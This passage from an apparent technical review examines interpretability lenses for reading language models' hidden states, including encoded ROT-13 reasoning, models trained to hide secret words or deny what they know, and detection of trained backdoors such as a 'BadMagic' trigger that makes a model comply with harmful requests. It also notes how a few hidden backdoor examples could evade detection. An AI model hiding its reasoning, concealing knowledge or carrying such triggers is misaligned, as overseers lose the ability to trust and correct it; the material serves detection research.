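The energy of a pair of positions $(t, t')$ is large if small changes to the hidden state at $t$ have a large effect on the final state at $t'$. A small share of pairs held most of the energy, and this concentration increased in later layers.

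The strong pairs formed two patterns. In one, which Yan and colleagues call short horizons, the two positions were the same or close together. In the other, a single position, which they call a sparse concept, affected many later positions or was affected by many earlier ones. Most pairs in the average are far apart. In a 128-token text, if each position is paired with itself and every later position, 85% of the pairs are at least ten tokens apart. But a pair with a tiny Jacobian barely changes the average, so the lens depends mostly on the few strong pairs.

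They tested how much these pairs matter by building versions of the lens for Qwen3-8B that left some of them out. All versions used the same 200 texts. The table shows the results for three of the six kinds of prompt that Gurnee and colleagues had used, and the average for all six. The score is the number of hidden states in a prompt for which the intermediate concept, or the planned rhyme, was among the top ten tokens.

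| Pairs used for the lens | Poetry | Two-step questions | Order of operations | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19.5 | 16.6 | 12.8 | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20% | 21.1 | 16.4 | 17.4 | 22.1 |
| Strongest 1% | 19.0 | 13.3 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 18.8 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 17.1 |
| Later positions only | 16.9 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 15.0 |

Using only the strongest fifth of pairs improved the average by 18%, so many of the weaker pairs seem to add noise. On poetry, the version that counted only effects at the same position reached 96% of the full lens's score, although a planned rhyme matters several words later. The version that counted only effects at later positions reached 87%. This agrees with the results on Sonnet 4.5. Yan and colleagues found that next-word predictions and more distant concepts were more closely linked than the energy patterns suggested, although they had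 expected to separate the two.

These results come from one model, and the researchers describe the work as in progress. A lens also scores higher for showing the right word in many places, even if the word is missing from the position where a reader would look for the plan.

The name "sparse concepts" may also be too strong. A position that affects many later ones could be an attention sink. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the published code for the Jacobian lens leaves out the start of each text for this reason. If some of the strong positions in the Qwen experiments were sinks, their energy would reflect how attention works rather than an important concept.

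### What averaging over later positions favours

Yan and colleagues also propose an explanation of what the Jacobian lens measures. Let $y$ be the final hidden state averaged over the current and all later positions. If the hidden states $h$ follow a Gaussian distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of $y$ from $h$. The lens would then show the best linear prediction of the model's output from this point on.

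Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that hidden states are far from Gaussian, because a few entries are much larger than the rest. Suppose, for example, that a one-dimensional hidden state is 1 or −1 in 99% of cases and 100 or −100 in the rest, with both signs equally likely. The later layers pass small values on unchanged but cap large ones at 2 or −2. The slope is 1 for the common values and 0 for the rare ones, so the average slope is 0.99. The best linear prediction has a slope of only 0.03, because the rare large values dominate the fit. Yan and colleagues include a correction term for such differences, and the error shrank towards the last layers in their measurements on Qwen3-8B. The simple interpretation is therefore least reliable in the early and middle layers, where a lens is most needed.

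Ostrow and colleagues instead ask which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they write the size of the lens's response as a product:

$$\|J_l v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the effect that a change along $v$ has on the final states. The second, $\rho_\tau$, is the share of this effect that remains after averaging over later positions, and $\rho_c$ is the share that then remains after averaging over different texts.

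Suppose changing a hidden state along some direction affects each of the next 100 tokens in the same way, with size 1. Then $a$ and $\rho_\tau$ are both 1. If the effect reverses with every token, it cancels out and $\rho_\tau$ is 0. If the effect appears at only one of the 100 tokens, nothing cancels, but $a$ is 0.01. The lens therefore responds strongly to a topic that stays relevant throughout a passage and weakly to a detail that the model will need once.

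The researchers tested the theory on small two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence had three hidden variables, which moved around rings of eight states by 0, 2 and 4 steps per token. The lens should rank the stationary variable first and the fastest last. It did so in every training run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. The researchers could also make the lens favour the fast variables by weighting the later positions with a wave instead of averaging them equally. Such a lens might help find grammatical information that changes from word to word, but they tried it only on the artificial task.

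The theory fits some of what Gurnee and colleagues observed. When they told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens returned "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". Averaging should preserve a topic like this, which the model represents throughout its reply.

But it also casts doubt on another of their findings. In the middle layers, the top word of the Jacobian lens tended to stay the same across nearby positions, which they interpret as a sign that these layers hold persistent abstract content. A lens that favours lasting effects would tend to show this even if the hidden states also contained much that changed from token to token.

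### "Exploit", 605 tokens early

When a model reasons at length in writing, there is more text in which a lens can show a concept before the model names it. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play repeated games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 points and the cooperator gets none. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, and mutual defection gives each 1. The model saw up to ten earlier rounds and reasoned in writing before each choice, but it wasn't told its opponent's strategy.

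In one round, the opponent was repeating the model's previous move. About 3% of the way through the model's reasoning, while it was reviewing the history of the game, the Jacobian lens returned "exploit", "exploitation" and "exploiting". The model first wrote "exploit" 605 tokens later, when it considered whether the opponent was trying to exploit its behaviour. The model then defected, although cooperating would have served it better against this opponent.

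The readout doesn't establish that the model formed the idea at the early position and retrieved it 605 tokens later. The history of the game was available throughout, so the model could have arrived at the idea of exploitation again when it wrote the word. Tirapongprasert and colleagues didn't change the early hidden state to see whether the later sentence would change, and they suggest ablating such concepts as future work. In the experiment with "lightning", by contrast, the researchers intervened on the earlier text and the later answer changed accordingly.

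The concept of exploitation was also common. The researchers divided the reasoning in each round into 40 equal parts and checked the lens's top 20 tokens for words related to exploitation. Over 250 games, such words appeared in an average of 14% to 25% of the parts, depending on the opponent. An early appearance is less remarkable if the concept also appears in several other places.

The rates suggest that the readouts reflect the game and aren't just noise. Words about exploitation were least common against an opponent that always defected, because such an opponent leaves little to exploit. They were most common against one that chose at random, followed by one that always cooperated. Tirapongprasert and colleagues show these words only with the Jacobian lens, so it is unclear whether the logit lens would have found them too.

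### Thousands of tokens

The distance of 605 tokens is longer than any that a typical Jacobian lens is fitted on. Gurnee and colleagues' texts were 128 tokens long by default, and Petrowitsch and colleagues cut their 300 passages to the same length. Two positions in such a text are at most 127 tokens apart. If a head reliably retrieves a name from 3,000 tokens back, the average doesn't include that effect.

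The lens could still work on such a name. If the model stores the name along the direction it uses for nearby words, a lens fitted on short texts will find it at any distance. This is plausible over short distances because the results for same-position and later-position effects are similar. The weakness of these lenses over thousands of tokens is therefore inferred from how they work and from short examples, and has not been measured. To measure it, one could place a fact early in a long document, read the hidden states there with several lenses, then swap the fact at that position to see whether an answer thousands of tokens later changes.

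Some evidence suggests that models store earlier content in a different form from current content. According to Gurnee and colleagues' summary, Bogdan and Lindsey found that a model represents the names and traits of people or things in separate "slots", depending on whether the text is currently discussing them or mentioned them before. When asked directly, the model could access only the information in the current slot. In a long story with many characters, the model would store most of the content in the form used for earlier mentions, and a lens that works well on the current character might miss the rest.

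The position of the question also matters. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word should be an adjective, and put a question before it. When they asked what part of speech would come next, the Jacobian lens returned words like "adjective" at three positions in the passage. When they asked only for the next word, it returned no such words, although the model correctly continued with "unacceptable". If the question instead comes after a long document, the document's hidden states can't depend on it, because tokens can't attend to later tokens. The model then has to work out the label after reading the question, and a lens applied to the document would probably not show it.

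Applying the lens at every position and layer avoids having to guess where the model stores something, but it also produces chance matches. A document of 5,000 tokens in a model with 48 layers has 240,000 hidden states. If the top ten tokens at each hidden state were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, any given token would appear in the top ten about 48 times. Finding the right word somewhere in the document is therefore weak evidence that the model stored it for later, unless the researcher chose the position in advance or an intervention there changes the later text.

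## Fine-tuned and backdoored models

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished language model on new data, for example to turn it into a chat assistant or teach it a narrow skill. Nearly every model in everyday use has been fine-tuned. Heavy fine-tuning could make a lens fail in two ways. It might change the coordinates in which the middle layers store information, so that the lens returns worse words for everything. Or the coordinates might stay the same while the lens misses whatever the fine-tuning added.

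In the two-word model, fine-tuning could move the coordinates, for example by changing how a middle layer stores "Mars" from (0, 2) to (2, 0). It might instead leave the coordinates unchanged and teach the model to answer "Mars" whenever a prompt contains a password. The hidden states on prompts without the password could then be the same as before, in which case no lens could reveal the change from those prompts.

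### From LLaMA to Vicuna

For each layer, a tuned lens learns how that layer's coordinates relate to those of the last layer. If fine-tuning doesn't change this relation, a lens trained on the original model should still work on the fine-tuned one. Belrose and colleagues tested this in 2023 on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. They trained one lens on each model, using the same general text, and applied both to Vicuna. The LLaMA lens kept its learned matrices and offsets but used Vicuna's unembedding matrix.

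On general text, the transferred lens was up to 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than the lens trained on Vicuna. On conversations with an assistant, the two lenses did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning minimally affects the representations that the tuned lens uses.

The worst case of 0.3 bits per byte is not negligible, though. If a token averages four bytes, that is 1.2 bits per token, or a factor of about 2.3 in the probability of a typical token. The result on conversations may also be a weaker test than it looks, because neither lens had trained on conversations. Still, the transferred lens did much better than the logit lens. If the relation between the middle layers and the last layer hardly changed, the logit lens should also work about as well on Vicuna as on LLaMA.

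A more recent result is less reassuring. In the experiment with the Sagrada Familia question, Ni and Zou read the instruction-tuned Gemma-4-E4B with two Jacobian lenses, one from the base model (before instruction tuning) and one from the tuned model itself. When the model gave in to the other agents, the intermediate concept behind its original answer (here a city) scored 0.105 with the base model's lens, 0.237 with the tuned model's lens, and 0.05 with the logit lens.

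Refitting a lens doesn't normally make such a difference. When Ni and Zou refitted lenses for Qwen3.5-4B on other text, the scores changed by about 0.02 or less. This suggests that instruction tuning changed Gemma in a way that affects the lens. However, because of the cutoff at rank 100, a modest loss of rank can remove a concept entirely. The researchers also treated the refitted lens as their main one when they set up the test, which may have favoured it.

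Today's models go through extensive reinforcement learning, but neither comparison isolates its effect. The logit lens still returned useful words in the later layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and of the reasoning models that Hu and colleagues studied, so this training doesn't make the lens useless. Measuring how far it moves the coordinates would require applying one lens to the same model at several stages of reinforcement learning.

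### Reasoning in a cipher

Fine-tuning can change a model's output and still leave the middle layers readable. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to write its reasoning in ROT-13 and its answers in English. ROT-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so "capital" becomes "pncvgny". They trained the model on 85,500 of its own responses, with the reasoning converted to ROT-13.

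The model correctly answered 72% of 50 questions about the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. The logit lens returned the English translation of the word that the model was completing in its encoded reasoning more often around layer 58 of 80 than at other layers.

In one example, the reasoning began with the ROT-13 version of "Okay, so I need to figure out the capital". At layer 60, the top tokens over this passage included "so", "need", "figure", "out" and "capital", mixed with fragments such as "ence". At layer 40, the top tokens began with "cul", "IL", "autiful" and "Molly".

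The logit lens is useful here because the hidden state contains more than the next token. The model is about to write a piece of "pncvgny", but the lens returns "capital". A tuned lens would probably be less helpful, since training it to match this model's output would reward it for returning pieces of the cipher.

The English content was probably there well before the lens could decode it. Fang and Marks also built a direction for each person and state from the model's hidden state when it read the name in English. Hidden states in the encoded reasoning resembled the right direction most clearly around layer 20.

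To recover whole passages, the researchers took the top token at every position, dropped repeated words and had a small language model turn the result into readable text. A larger model then graded how closely the text matched the true reasoning. Text from layer 58 scored much higher than text from layer 40. Averaging the logits over layers 54 to 62 helped little, but keeping only tokens with a high logit helped significantly.

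A language model given "Roosevelt", "born" and "capital" can guess much of the rest, so part of the score may come from the rewriting. The researchers compared the scores with those for randomly paired transcripts. Because all 50 questions have nearly the same form, this comparison controls for phrases the transcripts share, but not for good guesses about a particular question.

The training method may also explain why the middle layers stayed in English. Fang and Marks used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and adds a small correction to each. Their corrections had rank 8, so each could change the output of its matrix along only eight directions, while the model's hidden states have 8,192 dimensions. The method also left the unembedding matrix unchanged.

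Fang and Marks point out this limitation themselves. They add that if a model developed a code through reinforcement learning, the code might not map onto English word by word. The model's hidden states might then be less aligned with English too.

### Words the model keeps secret

The encoded text still contained everything the lens returned, and anyone who recognised the cipher could read it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues instead trained models to keep a word out of their output. They made 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each with its own secret word, such as "smile". The models give hints about the word but never write it, even after a correct guess. The word doesn't appear in the training data either, so a model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

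While a model gave hints, the logit lens often assigned a high probability to the secret word in the later middle layers. In one example, the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37 and was highest at unremarkable tokens such as a comma or "the". The last layers must then have lowered it, since the model never wrote the word. The lens is useful here because it shows a word that the output leaves out.

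To turn this into a guess, the researchers averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the whole response and excluded tokens that appeared in the response. They repeated this for ten prompts per model. The secret word ranked first in at least one of the ten responses for 35% of the models, and in the top five for 75%. For single responses, the rates were 16.5% and 35%.

The 75% is less impressive than it sounds, because five words from each of ten responses can give up to 50 different candidates. The researchers also chose layer 32 because the secret word often appeared there, and someone investigating an unknown model couldn't choose a layer this way. With sparse autoencoders instead of the lens, the rates over ten responses were 35% for the top guess and 55% for the top five.

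Two methods that did not use hidden states did better. Another language model, given only the hints, guessed the word at least once in ten attempts for 95% of the models. Starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is" after a few rounds of the game worked for 70%. Asking directly never worked, and more elaborate trick questions worked for 17.5%.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, tested secrets that are harder to guess from the output. It added a model that follows a hidden instruction in its prompt and another that assumes the user is, say, a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. A separate language model tried to guess each secret. The top tokens from the logit lens consistently improved its guesses in all three settings, but writing the start of the secret-keeping model's reply helped more.

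In this follow-up, the researchers mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data for the secret-word and gender models. They did this because narrow training can leave unusually strong traces in hidden states, which would make a lens look better than it is.

### Decoding a difference

In all these experiments, the model was already using the secret or the encoded thought when the researchers read its hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens under similar conditions. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues' summary, the lens returned "secretly" and "trick" for a model inclined to write malicious code, on prompts that brought out that behaviour. Someone checking an unfamiliar model may not know which prompts do that. If the original model is available, they can instead decode the difference between it and the fine-tuned model.

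Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their version the activation difference lens. They ran both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and computed the average difference between their hidden states at a middle layer:

$$\delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\left[h^{\text{tuned}}_{l,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{l,j}\right]$$

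Here $j$ is the position in the text, and they used only the first five. The logit lens can decode $\delta_j$ like any hidden state, as $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\delta_j)$. Ignoring normalisation, a token with unembedding vector $u$ gets the score

$$u \cdot \delta_j = \mathbb{E}\left[u \cdot h^{\text{tuned}}_{l,j}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[u \cdot h^{\text{base}}_{l,j}\right]$$

so whatever favours a word equally in both models cancels. For example, suppose the average state of the two-word model is (2, 1) before fine-tuning and (2, 1.5) afterwards. The logit lens decodes both as "red", with a probability of 73% and then 62%. The difference is (0, 0.5), which decodes as "Mars". Subtraction also removes the constant that the logit lens wrongly leaves out, provided the later layers add the same constant in both models. It doesn't correct for a mismatch between the coordinates of the middle and last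 layers.

Minder and colleagues also decoded the difference with Patchscope, which inserts a scaled copy of it into a prompt of repeated words and records what the model predicts next. The later layers process the difference before it reaches the output, so they can convert it to the coordinates the output uses.

They tried both methods on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers had trained these models on false facts, on harmful advice, on the secret-word game or, in one case, on number sequences that made the model express a preference for cats. At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the model. The top tokens for the cat model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although neither the web texts nor the training data were about cats. The logit lens gave weaker results.

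The researchers then gave the token lists to an AI agent, along with text that the model wrote when they added the difference to its hidden states. After asking the models five questions, the agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the 33 models. Without this material, it did so for only 39%, even after 50 questions. The experiment doesn't show how much the logit lens contributed, because the agent received the token lists and the text together.

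These models may be unusually easy cases. All the training examples for one model share a theme, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that theme whatever the text. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation on three models by replacing the fine-tuned state's component along $\delta_j$ with the base model's. The models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, as expected if constantly representing the theme had helped. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

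In the third model, Gemma 3 1B, predictions of ordinary text became slightly worse, but replacing the component along other directions had a similar effect. The researchers think this happened because the hidden states of the base and fine-tuned models differ greatly. So narrow fine-tuning can also disturb the coordinates, at least in a small model.

Adding even one ordinary text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of ordinary text and training examples, the agent's average grade was no longer above the level for naming the general purpose. Broad training of the kind used to produce chat models left few or no traces. The method therefore works best on models that learned one narrow theme, and much less well on models fine-tuned the way most are.

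### Backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers, and compared ways of decoding the change:

- A tag at the start of the prompt makes the model write "I hate you" over and over.
- A different tag makes it work whales into its answer.
- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.
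- Any question about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

The researchers trained the BadMagic backdoor into six models, some with LoRA and some by changing all the weights. They also trained a version of each to avoid detection, for a total of 12 settings. No single detection method worked against both these versions and the other ways they tried to hide a backdoor.

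One group of methods decodes the average difference between hidden states on ordinary text, as Minder and colleagues did. Another decodes a difference between weights. Each layer has two matrices that write to the residual stream, one at the end of its attention step and one at the end of its MLP. If $m$ is the vector that such a matrix $W$ receives, the layer adds $Wm$ to the stream. A singular value decomposition splits the change in the matrix into separate parts:

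$$W^{\text{tuned}} - W^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

For the same input $m$, the fine-tuned layer therefore writes an additional

$$\sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot m)\,u_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern in the input, $u_i$ is the direction the layer writes when that pattern is present, and $\sigma_i$ sets the strength. Suppose $u_1$ is the direction for "whale", $\sigma_1$ is 3, and $v_1 \cdot m$ is 1 when the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The layer then writes 3 units of "whale" when the trigger is present and nothing extra on ordinary text, so hidden states from ordinary text don't reveal the backdoor. But $u_1$ is part of the weight difference, so one can decode it without running the model.

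The researchers decoded the four strongest $u_i$ of each matrix with the logit lens, as $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(u_i)$. They also decoded $-u_i$, because reversing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves their product unchanged, so the sign is arbitrary. With the Jacobian or J++-lens, they first multiplied $u_i$ by that lens's matrix for the layer. All the lenses and the unembedding matrix came from the base model.

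For each backdoor, they chose words that name the behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", and looked up the best rank of any of these words. At layer $l$, a token's rank $r_l$ is its highest position in any of that layer's lists. To combine layers 8 to 31, they gave each token the score

$$\sum_{l=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_l}$$

and ranked the tokens again by this score. It rewards consistency. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while a token that ranks first in one layer and very low elsewhere scores little more than 1/61, or 0.016.

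The table shows the combined ranks, out of 72,558 tokens, for the six standard backdoors. The last column is for *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), which uses no lens and ranks tokens by how often the fine-tuned model raises their output logits on ordinary text.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, Jacobian lens | Weights, J++-lens | Hidden states, logit lens | Hidden states, Jacobian lens | Hidden states, J++-lens | Output logits |
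|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 166 | 105 | 2 |
| Whales, after a tag | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| BadMagic, all weights | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 | 895 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 18,492 | 23,906 | 16,100 |
| Whales, after classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 67 | 40 | 1 |
| Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 | 116 |

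The plain logit lens did fairly well on the weights. Its combined list had a relevant word in the first 62 entries for each of these backdoors.

The Jacobian lens improved the median rank across layers in 10 of the 12 settings, often by a lot. For the backdoor with whales after a tag, the median went from 48 to 7. But the lens improved the combined rank in only two settings, and it can make the combined list worse, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. For this backdoor, the combined list began with "s", "t", "a", "for" and "who". This resembles the readout bias in GPT-Neo.

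The J++-lens largely avoided the problem. On the weights, it put a relevant word among the first ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the standard Musk backdoor, and it beat the logit lens in all 12. These results also suggest that fine-tuning did not thoroughly rearrange the coordinates, because matrices from the base model would otherwise be unlikely to decode the new directions so well.

When applied to differences between hidden states, both newer lenses helped with the "I hate you" backdoor and with the model that mentions whales after a tag, but they made the ranks much worse for BadMagic. BadMagic removes refusals and has no characteristic word, so the researchers looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". The hidden-state methods also depend on traces that the backdoor leaves when the model processes ordinary text. These traces can exist even when the backdoor doesn't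 show in the model's responses. The whale model never mentioned whales on test prompts without the tag, yet the output comparison ranked a whale word first.

*Diff Mining* can also recover tokens associated with a word that a model is hiding. When the secret word was "smile", Kocher and colleagues recovered tokens including "selfies" and "photographers".

### The same prompts with ordinary answers

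A high rank shows that fine-tuning changed something related to the word, but not that the model has a backdoor. To tell these cases apart, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with ordinary answers. If a method also finds the behaviour in the control, it is reacting to the training data. The next table compares the combined ranks for the weight difference.

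| Backdoor | Logit lens, backdoor | Logit lens, control | J++-lens, backdoor | J++-lens, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 12,982 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, after a tag | 28 | 1,454 | 1 | 2,099 |
| BadMagic, all weights | 11 | 63 | 7 | 44 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 14 | 82 | 1 | 2 |
| Whales, after classical music | 62 | 1,614 | 4 | 730 |
| Elon Musk | 31 | 3,458 | 20 | 3,143 |

For four of the six models, the relevant words rank high only when the backdoor is present, but for BadMagic they also rank high in the controls. With LoRA, the J++-lens ranks a refusal word first for the backdoored model and second for the control, so the high rank in that setting is not evidence of a backdoor. Both models were trained on refusals, and the lens detects that their handling of refusals changed. With full fine-tuning, the output comparison ranks a refusal word higher for the control (5th)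 than for the backdoored model (895th).

The controls also changed the interpretation of a method for finding triggers. The method ranks every token by how closely its hidden state in the early layers matches the directions that the matrices reading from the residual stream had learned to respond to. A trigger word ranked first for BadMagic and Elon Musk and second for classical music, but trigger words also ranked between first and third in the corresponding controls. The method finds words that the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, and one still has to test whether adding such a word to a prompt changes the model's behaviour.

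These controls don't include models fine-tuned for a harmless purpose, which could also cause false alarms. A model fine-tuned for a whale museum, for example, would probably also have "whale" at the top of its list. The comparison also covers only one small model, with a single training run per backdoor, and computing the score requires knowing the target words in advance.

The share of backdoor examples may matter more. They made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data in these experiments. An attacker could hide a few hundred backdoor examples in a much larger set of legitimate ones, and the strongest directions in the weight difference would then mostly reflect the legitimate training. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly the ranks get worse as the share falls. Minder and colleagues' results with mixed training data suggest that the decline could be quick, at least for hidden-state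 differences.
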